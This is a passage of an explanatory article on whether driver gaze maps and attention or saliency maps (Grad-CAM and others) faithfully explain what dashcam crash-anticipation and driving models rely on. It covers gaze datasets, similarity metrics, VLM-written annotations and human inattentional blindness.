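# Driver gaze and attention maps as explanations of what a driving video model focuses on before a crash

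## What does it mean to explain a driving model with an attention map?

A driving video model is a neural network that uses footage from a car's camera to estimate things such as how likely a crash is or where to steer. People can't interpret the network's millions of internal numbers by reading them, so researchers often try to explain an output by laying a heat map over the video frame. The map is bright over some cars, cyclists or stretches of road and dark elsewhere. It is usually called an attention map or saliency map, and most people read it as showing what the model was focusing on.

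Some researchers train a network to reproduce where human drivers look and offer the result as an explanation. Others take a map from the driving model itself and compare it with drivers' recorded eye movements. In their survey *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation*, Fang, Qiao and colleagues (2023) write that driver attention provides "a kind of interpretation for why the objects are focused" in critical situations. The kind of interpretation matters, because a map can look right to people, accurately reflect the model, or highlight an object that mattered to the crash, and any of these can be true without the others.

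### What goes in and what comes out

Accident anticipation means predicting from dashcam video whether a crash is about to happen, whereas accident detection locates a crash in footage that already contains one. At each frame, an anticipation model uses the video up to that moment to produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and the system warns when the score passes a threshold.

*Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2021) describes one such pipeline. An image network turns each frame into a feature map, a coarse grid with several hundred numbers in every cell. A recurrent unit merges each new frame into a running summary of recent frames. A last layer gives two raw scores, for "accident" and "no accident", and a softmax turns them into a probability by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum. Many other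 models first run an object detector and process each detected box separately, usually up to 19 per frame. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) instead uses features of whole frames, which saves computation.

The training labels in such a pipeline record only whether a clip contains a crash and when it starts. They don't identify any object, so the network can use anything that separates crash clips from ordinary ones. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan point out that in the widely used Car Crash Dataset, the crash clips are mostly low-quality YouTube video, while the ordinary clips are high-quality footage from another source. A model can therefore do well on it by detecting picture quality. The two researchers left the dataset out of their evaluation.

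Planning and steering models output a driving action instead of a warning. *SteerVLA* (2026) writes the general form as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ, ℓₜ), a probability distribution over the next sequence of actions Aₜ, given the current camera view oₜ and a route command ℓₜ such as "turn left". The actions may be waypoints, which are points the car should pass through next. The network learns by imitating recorded expert driving. Many recent planners are vision-language-action models, which *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) describes as mapping images and context directly to future actions within one network.

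Most heat maps explain a single number, such as a risk score. A planned path consists of many numbers, so somebody has to choose which one to explain (the speed at the next waypoint or the sideways shift at the last one, for example), and a different choice can give a different map.

### A car, a van and a cyclist

In a hypothetical crash, a car approaches a junction slightly too fast on a wet road. A van ahead is leaving the junction, and a cyclist is crossing from the right. The cyclist comes into view two seconds before the car hits them. One second before impact, an anticipation model running on the dashcam video gives a risk score of 0.80. A researcher later overlays a heat map on that frame. The map could be one of four things, and we need to know which before we can judge whether it is any good.

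An attention map may be a recorded gaze map, which shows where people looked. An eye tracker logs where people's eyes point while they drive or watch a clip on a screen, and researchers pool the points and blur them into a heat map. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, blur each point with a bell curve whose spread is one degree of visual angle, which is roughly the size of the patch a person sees sharply and also allows for the tracker's error. Pooling can hide differences between viewers. If half of them looked at a van and half at a cyclist, the map has two bright patches, though perhaps nobody looked at both. Such maps also lack object labels, as Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Scene to Object*, so a bright patch covering the van's rear corner and the cyclist's front wheel doesn't show which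 of them people were looking at.

A predicted gaze map is a network's estimate of where a driver would look. The network takes in a frame and outputs a value from 0 to 1 for every pixel, and it is trained on recorded gaze maps. A map predicted from the road scene alone does not depend on where the actual driver is looking. *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) does measure the driver, using a camera facing them to work out which object they are looking at.

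Attention weights are numbers inside the model that set how much each region, object or frame contributes to the next computation. In a transformer, the most common design with such weights, each item has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, which the layer gets by multiplying the item's features by three separate learned matrices. Stack the queries of all items into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V. The layer then computes

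softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the vectors. Each query multiplied by each key gives a match score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. If the scaled match scores are 2 for the van, 1 for the cyclist and 0 for a parked car, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

That 0.67 only multiplies the van's value vector, so it doesn't mean the van accounts for two thirds of the decision. If the vector is close to zero, or if later layers cancel what it adds, the van hardly affects the risk score. A model can also have more than one set of weights. VAGNet's transformer encoder has two layers with four attention heads each, so it has eight sets, and they weight frames rather than objects. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) presents a steering model that does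 have weights over image regions, and displays them as a heat map.

An attribution map is calculated from the trained model and shows which pixels or regions its output is sensitive to. Recorded gaze maps, predicted gaze maps, attention weights and attribution maps look much the same as heatmaps over a photograph, but only the last two are about the model rather than people.

### How Grad-CAM works

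Karim and colleagues apply the attribution method Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to their accident score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* mainly for image classifiers, but it works for any differentiable output, such as a steering angle.

Take the feature map from a late convolutional layer, a layer that still keeps track of where things are in the image. It has many channels, each responding to some visual pattern, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of channel k at grid cell (i, j). Let y be the score to explain, here the raw accident score before the softmax. The gradient ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) is the rate at which y would change if that one value rose slightly. Averaging it over all Z cells gives the channel's importance:

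αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Then add up the channels, each multiplied by its importance, and set negative results to zero, which is what the function ReLU does:

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

Suppose one channel responds to wheels and has importance 0.5, while another responds to open road and has importance −0.3. In the cell containing the cyclist, the channels have values 4 and 1, so the map value is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. In a cell of empty road, the values are 0 and 5, so the sum is −1.5, and the map shows 0 because negative sums are set to 0.

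The attention map is coarse. Karim and colleagues use frames of 224 by 224 pixels and a grid of 14 by 14, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide, and a distant cyclist can be smaller than a single cell. The smooth blobs in the final picture come from stretching the grid back to full size.

The other limit is the ReLU, which Selvaraju and colleagues include to keep only the features that raise the score. Suppose the departing van lowers the risk score because, in the training clips, a clearing junction seldom led to a crash. Removing the van would then raise the score, which makes the van a relevant object, meaning one whose removal would change the model's output by more than noise. A Grad-CAM map for "accident" can still be blank where the van is.

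A more general problem underlies both. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but people usually want to know what would happen if the object weren't there. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish the two and warn that attribution results become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. They also argue that every such method builds in choices. One is the reference, which determines whether an "absent" van is replaced by a black rectangle, a blur, or clean road. Two methods with different references can produce different maps of the same model on the same frame without either containing an error.

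### Plausible, faithful, and what caused the crash

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations of language models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, defines faithfulness in nearly the same way for driving and cautions that saliency maps are not always faithful.

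Go back to the junction and suppose the researcher can erase objects from the frame and run the model again. With the cyclist erased, the score goes from 0.80 to 0.79. With the van erased it falls to 0.25. So this model's output depends on the van. (Here the van raises the score; in the Grad-CAM example it lowered it. Both are possible, and nobody can tell which by looking at the frame.)

A heat map that highlights the cyclist would be plausible, since most people would look there, but unfaithful if the model computed risk from something else. This could easily happen if one branch of the network learned to reproduce gaze and another learned to compute risk, because the gaze branch can highlight the cyclist regardless of what the risk branch uses.

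A heat map with its patch on the van would be faithful but implausible. Many viewers would conclude that the map was broken, when the fault is in the model. The picture-quality problem in the Car Crash Dataset gives a more extreme example. If a model relies on compression artefacts, a faithful map would be scattered over sky and tarmac. The map would look meaningless, but it would be very useful to an engineer because it would reveal the model's fault.

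Neither map shows the cause of the crash. The car hit the cyclist because the cyclist was crossing, the car was going too fast and the road was wet. The map that highlights the van shows none of this. The map that highlights the cyclist marks the person who was hit but not the car's speed, which isn't located in any region of the frame. A better model, whose score depended on the cyclist, could have a map that was both plausible and faithful, but the map still wouldn't show why the car couldn't stop.

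In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a related distinction between explanations that are true to the model and those that are true to the data. Someone denied a loan by a bank's model wants to know which features that model used. A biologist who fits a model to gene data wants to know which genes are associated with the outcome, and doesn't much care which of them the model uses. For a linear model, a feature's true-to-the-model credit is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its coefficient times its distance from the average, so a feature with a zero coefficient gets none. Credit that is true to the data spreads over correlated features, including ones the model doesn't use. If most cyclists in the training clips ride beside painted cycle lanes, the paint gets some credit too.

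An engineer trying to explain a false alarm is like the loan applicant. A crash investigator is more like the biologist but needs more than correlations, because paint that appears alongside cyclists in thousands of clips did not cause the crash under investigation.

Researchers can test whether a heat map is faithful by treating it as a claim about which inputs matter more, then changing part of the input or the model and measuring how the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they wouldn't need the explanation. Human-made labels for the right answer don't help either, because they bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, with a method faithful enough for some models or some kinds of input. *Enhancing Understanding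 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls the validation of faithfulness an open problem, since every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

Heat maps also rely on the assumption that the parts of an image contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it, and it fits crashes poorly. For example, a van might matter only because it was hiding a cyclist, and a heat map can't show that with one brightness value per region.

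### Scoring how alike two maps are

Researchers usually use a score to support the claim that a model's map agrees with drivers' gaze. These scores come from research on predicting eye movements. *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023) describes how researchers later adapted them to attribution maps. Some scores use fixations, the separate points where the eyes came to rest, while others use the blurred gaze map.

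Normalized scanpath saliency, or NSS, uses fixations. Subtract the saliency map's mean μ from every pixel, divide by its standard deviation σ, and average the result over the N fixated pixels:

NSS = (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − μ)/σ

Suppose a frame has five pixels with saliency values 0, 0, 1, 2 and 7. Their mean is 2. The squared distances from the mean are 4, 4, 1, 0 and 25, which average 6.8, so the standard deviation is about 2.61. A fixation on the last pixel scores (7 − 2)/2.61, or about 1.92. A fixation on the fourth pixel scores 0, and a fixation on the first scores about −0.77. If there is one fixation on the fourth pixel and one on the fifth, the NSS is the average of their scores, about 0.96.

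Now suppose people mostly looked at the fourth pixel. The blurred gaze map Q is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, and the saliency map P is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, both scaled to add up to 1. The saliency map's peak is one pixel off. The common measures score these maps as follows, using a single fixation on the fourth pixel for NSS and AUC.

| Measure | What it computes | Perfect match | Chance | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
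| NSS | Average standardized saliency at fixated pixels | No fixed maximum | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation (CC) | Pearson correlation of the two maps over all pixels | 1 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Similarity (SIM) | Sum over pixels of the smaller of Pᵢ and Qᵢ | 1 | No fixed value | 0.50 |
| KL divergence | Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Pᵢ), where lower is better | 0 | No fixed value | 0.63 |
| AUC | Probability that a fixated pixel is brighter than an unfixated one | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

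The same pair of maps scores at chance on NSS but respectably on AUC. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses only the ranking of the pixels, so changing the 7 to 700 doesn't affect it. Faint brightness in the wrong places also has little effect on AUC, but it lowers NSS.

KL divergence heavily penalizes a saliency map that is zero where the gaze map is not. If the fourth pixel's saliency moves to the fifth, so that the map reads 0, 0, 1, 0, 9, KL rises from 0.63 to about 25. The exact figure depends on the tiny constant that programmers add to avoid dividing by zero. SIM penalizes a missed region more than a spurious one and is sensitive to how much each map was blurred, while CC penalizes the two errors equally. Because the measures weight errors differently, reporting only one can hide some errors. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend NSS or CC for general benchmarks.

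A map can also score well without using the image, because people's fixations cluster near the middle and a blob in the centre matches some of them. On the 300 photographs that Bylinskii and colleagues use for calibration, such a blob has an NSS of 0.92 and an AUC of 0.78. This problem is probably worse in dashcam video, since the road ahead tends to sit in the middle of the frame. A variant called shuffled AUC takes its unfixated points from where people looked in other images, which brings the blob's score back to about 0.5.

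All these measures score plausibility. None of the formulas uses the model's output, so replacing the risk score with a random number and keeping the map would give the same NSS.

### Scoring the warning

Researchers judge the warnings themselves by average precision and time-to-accident. Precision is the share of warnings that a crash follows, and recall is the share of crashes that got a warning. Both depend on the threshold, the risk score above which the model warns, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall across thresholds. Suppose two crash clips peak at risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two ordinary clips at 0.8 and 0.2. A threshold just below 0.9 catches one crash with no false alarm, so precision is 1 at a recall of one half. A threshold just below 0.6 catches both crashes but adds one false alarm, so precision falls to two thirds. The average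 of the two precisions is about 0.83. Fang and colleagues caution that average precision falls as a test set gains more ordinary clips, so values from different datasets aren't comparable.

Time-to-accident is the number of seconds between the model's first warning and the start of the crash. At ten frames per second, if the junction crash starts at frame 40 and the score first reaches the threshold at frame 22, the time-to-accident is 1.8 seconds. Lower thresholds give earlier warnings, so researchers often report the mean over many thresholds. A model that outputs 0.99 on every frame of every clip would score very well on this measure, so it needs to be reported alongside average precision. The first crossing also counts even if the score immediately drops back below the threshold, so brief fluctuations can improve a model's result.

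A longer warning time isn't always better. The cyclist comes into view at frame 20, so a model that warns at frame 7 gets credit for 3.3 seconds of warning even though something other than the cyclist triggered it.

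## How is drivers' gaze before a crash recorded and predicted?

Crashes are rare, so eye trackers in cars mostly record ordinary driving. Most gaze data on crashes therefore comes from people watching dashcam clips in a laboratory. This method uses existing footage, puts nobody at risk, and lets several people watch the same crash. However, the viewers aren't driving, so they may not look where a driver would have looked.

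### On the road, in the laboratory and in a simulator

DR(eye)VE, a widely used dataset of real driving, contains 74 five-minute drives by eight drivers wearing eye-tracking glasses (Palazzi, Solera and colleagues, 2016, *Learning Where to Attend Like a Human Driver*). A camera in the glasses films the driver's view while another on the roof films the road. Software transfers each gaze point from the first video to the second, then blurs the points and pools them over time to make a gaze map. Each map shows only one person's gaze because nobody can repeat a drive with the same traffic.

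Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, built the dataset BDD-A (Berkeley DeepDrive Attention) to cover harder situations. Its 1,232 clips show cars braking in busy areas, each running from 6.5 seconds before the braking to 3.5 seconds after. Forty-five people with more than a year's driving experience watched 200 clips each. The researchers asked them to imagine being a driving instructor in the passenger seat and to press the space bar whenever the student driver needed correcting or warning.

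Unlike BDD-A, which is about braking, DADA-2000 contains actual crashes. In *DADA*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) gathered 2,000 clips, averaging about 11 seconds, from public datasets and video sites and sorted them into 54 kinds of accident. They asked twenty people with at least three years' driving experience to watch the clips in a dimmed room, relax and imagine they were driving a real car.

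| | DR(eye)VE | BDD-A | DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footage | 74 drives, 6 hours | 1,232 clips, 3.5 hours | 2,000 clips, 6.1 hours |
| Events | Ordinary driving | Braking in busy areas | Crashes |
| Whose gaze | 8 drivers, one per drive | 45 viewers, at least 4 per clip | 20 viewers, at least 5 per clip |
| Task | Drive the car | Act as a driving instructor | Imagine driving |
| Pooling | One driver's gaze over about a second | Average of the viewers' gaze, smoothed | Every viewer's fixations, kept separate in the frame |

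Similar maps can mean different things because the datasets pool gaze differently. Two bright patches in a BDD-A map may come from different viewers, but in a DR(eye)VE map they come from one driver who looked at both places within about a second. DADA-2000 keeps each fixation as a separate spot, with larger spots for longer fixations, which preserves some of the information that averaging removes.

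Xia and colleagues point out that pooling gaze over time also makes the map less exact, because objects move while the gaze points accumulate. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second.

To compare laboratory gaze with road gaze, Xia and colleagues showed their viewers 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE. The laboratory maps covered a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in view. In one clip, they highlighted the car ahead and another car that suddenly reversed, while the driver's map highlighted part of a building. Online raters also tended to pick the laboratory maps as closer to where a good driver would look.

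Several people's gaze will usually land on more objects than one person's, even if each of them looks around exactly as the driver did, so the difference doesn't show that laboratory viewers watch the road better than drivers do. Xia and colleagues mention this possible effect of pooling. They add that people can keep track of an object without looking straight at it, and that someone watching from outside may attend to different things from the person driving. Comparing the driver with one laboratory viewer at a time would show how much of the difference comes from pooling.

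Researchers must also decide whether the map should show everywhere drivers look or only where they should look. Xia and colleagues treat glances at buildings and trees as noise and rely on averaging to remove them. Palazzi and colleagues have only one driver per scene, so they instead assume that distractions follow no pattern and that a network trained on many drives will therefore learn where a driver should look. That assumption seems doubtful for anything that distracts most people, such as a bright advertisement beside the road.

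Fang and colleagues tested how soon people look at the object about to be hit. They measured the delay from when half of the object had come into view to when the peak of the gaze map first landed on it. The longest average delay for any kind of accident was 13 frames, or 0.43 seconds, when the filming car hit a motorbike. With a delay that long in the junction crash, people would still look at the cyclist about a second and a half before the impact. Fang and colleagues conclude that gaze is a promising cue for predicting accidents.

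The grouping of the clips may have helped the viewers, though. They watched them in runs of 40, and the researchers put clips of the same kind of accident together as far as they could. Someone who has just watched a dozen cars hit motorbikes may well start looking for motorbikes, and a real driver gets no such preparation. The averages also cover only 26 kinds of accident, and only clips in which an object detector could find the object involved.

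Simulators let people drive through dangerous situations safely. For *DriverGaze360*, Govil, Stricker and Rambach recorded 19 people driving in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals, three large screens and two small displays as mirrors. The nine hours of driving include about 85 minutes of staged near misses, such as a half-hidden pedestrian stepping into the road. About 6% of the gaze went to the rear view, close to the 5–10% that Govil and colleagues cite for real roads. A gaze map drawn on forward dashcam video doesn't include these glances to the rear.

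Each frame again has gaze from only one driver, this time pooled over the 30 frames centred on it. The map for a given moment therefore includes looks from up to half a second later, which is a problem when using it to show what the driver had noticed by then.

### How a network learns to predict gaze

A gaze predictor learns from pairs, each consisting of some video frames and the recorded map of where people looked. The BDD-A model works on sequences of six frames, three per second:

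1. An image network called AlexNet, already trained on photographs and now kept fixed, turns each frame into a grid of features. The grid is 64 cells wide and 36 high, with 256 numbers in each cell.
2. Three small layers reduce the 256 numbers to 8.
3. A recurrent layer combines the result with the earlier frames.
4. A blur and a softmax turn the output into 2,304 probabilities, one per cell, which form the predicted gaze map.

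The target is the recorded gaze map on the same grid. With Qᵢ for the recorded value in cell i and Pᵢ for the predicted one, the loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ Qᵢ log Pᵢ

Suppose the recorded map has only three cells, with 0.6 on the road ahead, 0.3 on the cyclist and 0.1 on the van. A prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has a cross-entropy loss of 1.26. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.90, because people's gaze was spread out. The difference of 0.36 is the KL divergence between the recorded and predicted maps, so training that lowers the cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence.

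After each batch, the training program calculates how changing each adjustable number in the network would affect the loss, then shifts all of these numbers slightly to reduce it. Xia and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times on about 30,000 frames from 926 clips and kept the other 306 clips for testing.

Other teams use the same general approach with different inputs, losses or added tasks. Palazzi and colleagues use 16 frames at a time, and their loss is the mean squared difference between the maps. Fang and colleagues use five frames, along with a copy of each in which every pixel is labeled, for example as "road" or "car", and their loss is the KL divergence minus the correlation. The DriverGaze360 network also has to mark which objects the driver looked at. None of these losses includes whether a crash happened.

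### Why the middle of the road scores so well

Drivers mostly look straight ahead. In DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues found that as the car speeds up, average gaze moves closer to the vanishing point, where the road seems to meet the horizon. They suggest that looking there covers a lot of what matters, since the driver notices many objects while they are still far away.

A network can exploit this without using the image. If it outputs the same map P for every frame, its average loss is −Σ Q̄ᵢ log Pᵢ, where Q̄ is the average of all the recorded maps. This loss is lowest when P equals Q̄, so the best fixed output is the average gaze map, which is roughly a bright patch on the road ahead.

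Suppose people look at the road in nine frames out of ten and at a cyclist in the tenth. The best fixed map, which is the same for every frame, puts 0.9 on the road and 0.1 on the cyclist. Its loss is 0.11 on each road frame and 2.30 on the cyclist frame, which averages 0.33. A map that puts 0.5 on each has a loss of 0.69 on every frame. The fixed map's average loss is about half as large, even though it fails on the cyclist frame, which matters most.

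This baseline has been hard for networks to beat. On DR(eye)VE, the average map from the training drives had a correlation of 0.48 with the recorded gaze, while the first network that Palazzi and colleagues built reached only 0.44. They raised the network's correlation to 0.55 by training it on much smaller crops of each frame, so that the target was no longer always in the middle, and adding a second stage to sharpen the result. On stretches of driving where gaze had a correlation below 0.3 with that drive's average, the correlation fell to 0.17 for the average map from the training drives and 0.30 for the improved network.

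Centre bias affects other results too. Xia and colleagues tuned their BDD-A model on gaze recorded in the laboratory for some DR(eye)VE clips, then used it to predict the real drivers' gaze. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for a network trained on the drivers' own gaze. They take this as evidence that laboratory gaze can substitute for gaze recorded on the road. But an average gaze map scores nearly as high on the same dataset, so much of the agreement may just reflect both groups looking straight ahead.

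On DADA-2000, Fang and colleagues' gaze predictor had an AUC of 0.93 but a shuffled AUC of only 0.64, which corrects for the tendency of gaze to fall near the centre of the frame.

Xia and colleagues propose human weighted sampling as a remedy. For each training frame, they calculate the KL divergence between that frame's gaze map and the clip's average map. Frames with a divergence below 1 get a low, constant chance of selection. Between 1 and 3, rarer values get a higher chance, so that training covers the whole range evenly. Above 3, the chance stays constant, because otherwise the network might memorize a few odd frames. They also draw frames less often from the first second and last half second of a clip, when the breaks between clips may have distracted the viewers.

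The gain was modest. Over the whole test set, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.59 and the KL divergence stayed at 1.24. On frames whose gaze map had a divergence of more than 2 from the clip's average, the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.44 and the KL divergence fell from 1.71 to 1.67, but the confidence intervals overlapped. A fixed average map had a correlation of 0.36 on those frames.

The model was better than random selection at picking out pedestrians that viewers had looked at. Viewers had looked at 48% of the pedestrians it highlighted, compared with 33% of all the pedestrians that an object detector found.

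Human weighted sampling also relies on gaze moving away from its usual place when something important happens. If the car directly ahead brakes hard, everyone may keep looking at the centre, and the frame gets a low weight despite its importance. A roadside distraction can also draw gaze away and give an unimportant frame a high weight. Averaging over several viewers reduces the error from distractions, but it doesn't help when everyone correctly keeps looking at the centre.

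In their DualGaze-VLM system, Ke and colleagues change the loss instead. Part of the loss weights errors 15 times as heavily in places where people almost never look as in places where they look most. This heavily penalizes the network for ignoring the edges of the frame.

### Where the "why" texts come from

A predicted gaze map shows where drivers are likely to look, but not what they are looking at or why. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) try to add this information in *Where, What, Why*. Their dataset, W3DA, contains 69,980 frames from DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and LBW, another set of real driving recordings. They chose frames where the scene or the gaze had changed noticeably, and added a short description of what people were looking at and a sentence or so on why.

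The vision-language model Qwen-VL-Max drafted these texts. The researchers laid the gaze map over each frame as a greyscale mask and added facts such as the weather and type of road. They prompted the model to imagine driving, count the regions of attention, name each one and give a reason beginning with "To". A typical answer is that the driver is watching the vehicle ahead to keep a safe distance.

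Human experts then corrected the drafts by removing objects that weren't there, adding ones the model had missed, and changing reasons that didn't fit the scene or the traffic rules. The stated aim was to reflect "plausible cognitive processes of real drivers".

The texts supply likely reasons rather than the drivers' own, because the procedure doesn't include asking drivers or viewers why they looked where they did. For frames from BDD-A and DADA-2000, the text can't describe any one person's reason, since each map combines the gaze of at least four or five people. People may not know why their eyes moved, but asking them would at least provide evidence about the person who was looking.

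The corrections also make the texts more likely to describe good driving. Palazzi and colleagues found that drivers often look at buildings and trees that provide little information about the road. If a driver glanced at a shopfront out of curiosity, the text would probably describe watching for pedestrians, because curiosity doesn't really count as a driving objective.

The crash clips also introduce hindsight, because while a crash is developing, the prompt includes the accident's type and cause, which the viewers didn't know when they moved their eyes. In the junction example, the prompt could include the fact that the car is about to hit a cyclist. The model could then write that the driver is looking right to avoid the cyclist, although some of the viewers may have been looking at the van's indicator.

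Ke and colleagues report a more basic error, in which the text mentions something people weren't looking at. They call this "visual-bias hallucination" and attribute it to giving the annotating model the frame and the gaze map together. The model can then describe whatever stands out in the frame, even where the gaze map is dark. In one of their examples, the original annotation misses a black hatchback that people were looking at.

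Their own version of the dataset, G-W3DA, adds a check. A newer Qwen model first finds the bright spots in the gaze map, then names the objects at those places in the frame. A segmentation model, SAM3, outlines each named object, and the program measures the average gaze brightness inside each outline on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps outlines that score above 0.2. If none does, it keeps the brightest one, or leaves the mask blank if there was no gaze on any of them.

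Average gaze brightness inside the outlines rose from 0.18 with the original descriptions to 0.30 with the new ones. The program selects outlines by this same quantity, so the increase is less impressive than it sounds. The program can also still accept an object with very little gaze on it when there is nothing better, although Ke and colleagues call the new labels free of hallucination. The check can only establish that people looked at the hatchback, not why they did.

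### What the newer systems predict

LLada, the model that Zhou and colleagues trained on W3DA, joins an image encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. The language model writes the descriptions and the reasons. It also produces one special token, and a decoder combines that token's internal vector with the image features to draw the gaze map. LLada is trained to match both the recorded gaze and the W3DA texts.

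BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. LLada scored 0.44 for both normal driving and safety-critical situations, and 0.38 for accidents. No other system in the comparison scored above 0.31. A high score means that LLada's reasons resemble the ones in W3DA, including any mistakes those contain. Learning to write the texts also improved LLada's gaze maps. This isn't surprising, because Qwen-VL-Max wrote the texts with the gaze maps as input.

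*FSDAM* (Hamid, Cui and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on far less data, using 90 examples from BDD-A, each built around a moment when people's gaze shifted. For each example, GPT-4o wrote four sentences, on the scene, the current gaze, the next gaze and the reason, and people checked them. Most of the network is a frozen vision-language model. The model predicts gaze and generates text through separate pathways, because the researchers found that sharing one made the gaze maps worse.

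After training on 90 examples, FSDAM's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with recorded gaze on BDD-A, the same as LLada with full training. LLada retrained on the same 90 examples reached 0.37. With just five examples, FSDAM reached 0.58. Hamid and colleagues attribute this to the general knowledge already in the vision-language model, and they may be right. But five examples can't cover many kinds of hazard, so the result also suggests that much of the score comes from predicting ordinary patterns, such as drivers looking at the car ahead.

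DualGaze-VLM draws one map for the whole scene and a separate map for each object it describes. To draw an object's map, it takes the language model's internal state at the first word of that object's description and uses it to adjust the image features. Ke and colleagues compare the three systems on W3DA:

| Model | Normal driving | Safety-critical situations | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLada | KL 1.22, CC 0.58 | KL 1.23, CC 0.58 | KL 1.93, CC 0.40 |
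| FSDAM | KL 1.41, CC 0.58 | KL 1.22, CC 0.59 | KL 1.84, CC 0.44 |
| DualGaze-VLM | KL 1.23, CC 0.61 | KL 1.11, CC 0.62 | KL 1.70, CC 0.47 |

DualGaze-VLM has the best score in every column except KL divergence in normal driving, where LLada is very slightly ahead. Ke and colleagues attribute this gap to their weighted loss, which gives up a little accuracy in the centre to do better at the edges. This is plausible, but their ablations don't test it, because they vary the dataset and the mechanism that adjusts the image features, not the loss.

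All three systems predict gaze least reliably in accident scenes, where an accident anticipation model most needs explaining. Ke and colleagues attribute this to watermarks, lens distortion and unusual camera heights in the DADA-2000 clips. Gaze may also be harder to predict in these scenes, since Zhou and colleagues find that people look more widely from side to side in them.

The DriverGaze360 network predicts drivers' gaze and also marks the objects they looked at. It scored a KL divergence of 1.07 and a correlation of 0.67 on its own simulator data, and 1.65 and 0.51 on DADA-2000. Without the object-marking task, its simulator scores were slightly worse, at 1.13 and 0.65.

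Systems that write reasons alongside a gaze map can produce fluent text that doesn't match the map. Hamid's supplement to *FSDAM* shows a case where the text cites a traffic signal and vehicles in neighbouring lanes, while the predicted gaze is mostly on the car ahead. Hamid concludes that "textual plausibility alone is not sufficient evidence of faithful reasoning."

All of these systems predict where people look, and none of them by itself explains another model's decision. Given the junction frame, LLada might highlight the cyclist and write that the driver needs to be ready to stop. It would produce the same map and text whether the anticipation model's risk score was 0.80 or 0.02, because it has no access to that model.

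## If a driver looks at an object, does the object matter to the decision?

For a recorded gaze map to explain a driving decision, or to serve as the standard for a model's attention map, four things have to be true:

1. People attend to what their eyes point at.
2. They use what they attend to when they decide what to do.
3. What they use is what makes the scene dangerous.
4. A driving model should depend on the same things.

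Suppose the driver in the junction crash looks at the cyclist just before braking. The driver probably noticed the cyclist and braked because of them, the cyclist was probably the danger, and a good anticipation model's risk score would probably depend on the cyclist too. But each of these inferences can fail separately in other cases, and experiments on drivers show that some of them fail fairly often.

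### Looking without noticing

In a "looked but failed to see" crash, a driver checks the road, pulls out and hits someone in plain view, often a motorcyclist. *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error* (Robbins, Allen and colleagues, 2019) cites a British study in which more than a quarter of fatal motorcycle crashes involved another road user moving into the motorcyclist's path.

The usual explanation is inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something clearly visible because one's attention is elsewhere. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* describes the classic demonstration, in which most people counting the passes in a ball game missed a woman with an umbrella walking through the players.

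People can fail to notice a hazard even when they are looking out for one. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment in which Pammer and colleagues showed people photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and asked whether it was safe to drive there. One in ten failed to report a child running towards the road, and more than half failed to report a person standing close to it. However, the photographs appeared so briefly that some participants may never have looked directly at the person.

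Robbins and colleagues distinguished drivers who failed to look at a vehicle from those who looked but failed to notice it. Drivers sat in a real car in a simulator, facing a crossroads with a vehicle approaching from each side. The researchers first estimated the distance at which each driver would pull out in front of the vehicles half the time, which averaged about 82 metres. They then started the vehicles at that distance, stopped the simulation as the driver began to pull out, and asked which vehicles were there. In the last of three experiments, 45 drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. Three failed to report a car. Sixteen failed to report a motorcycle, and eleven of those sixteen had looked directly at it.

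These eleven drivers had looked at the motorcycle they failed to report for about as long as they looked at one they did report on another trial. When they failed to report the motorcycle, they pulled out 2.2 seconds after last looking at it, compared with 1.0 second when they reported it. During that interval they made an average of 1.55 large head movements, compared with 0.64 when they reported it. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the drivers saw the motorcycle and then forgot it, because new views of the junction displaced it from short-term memory.

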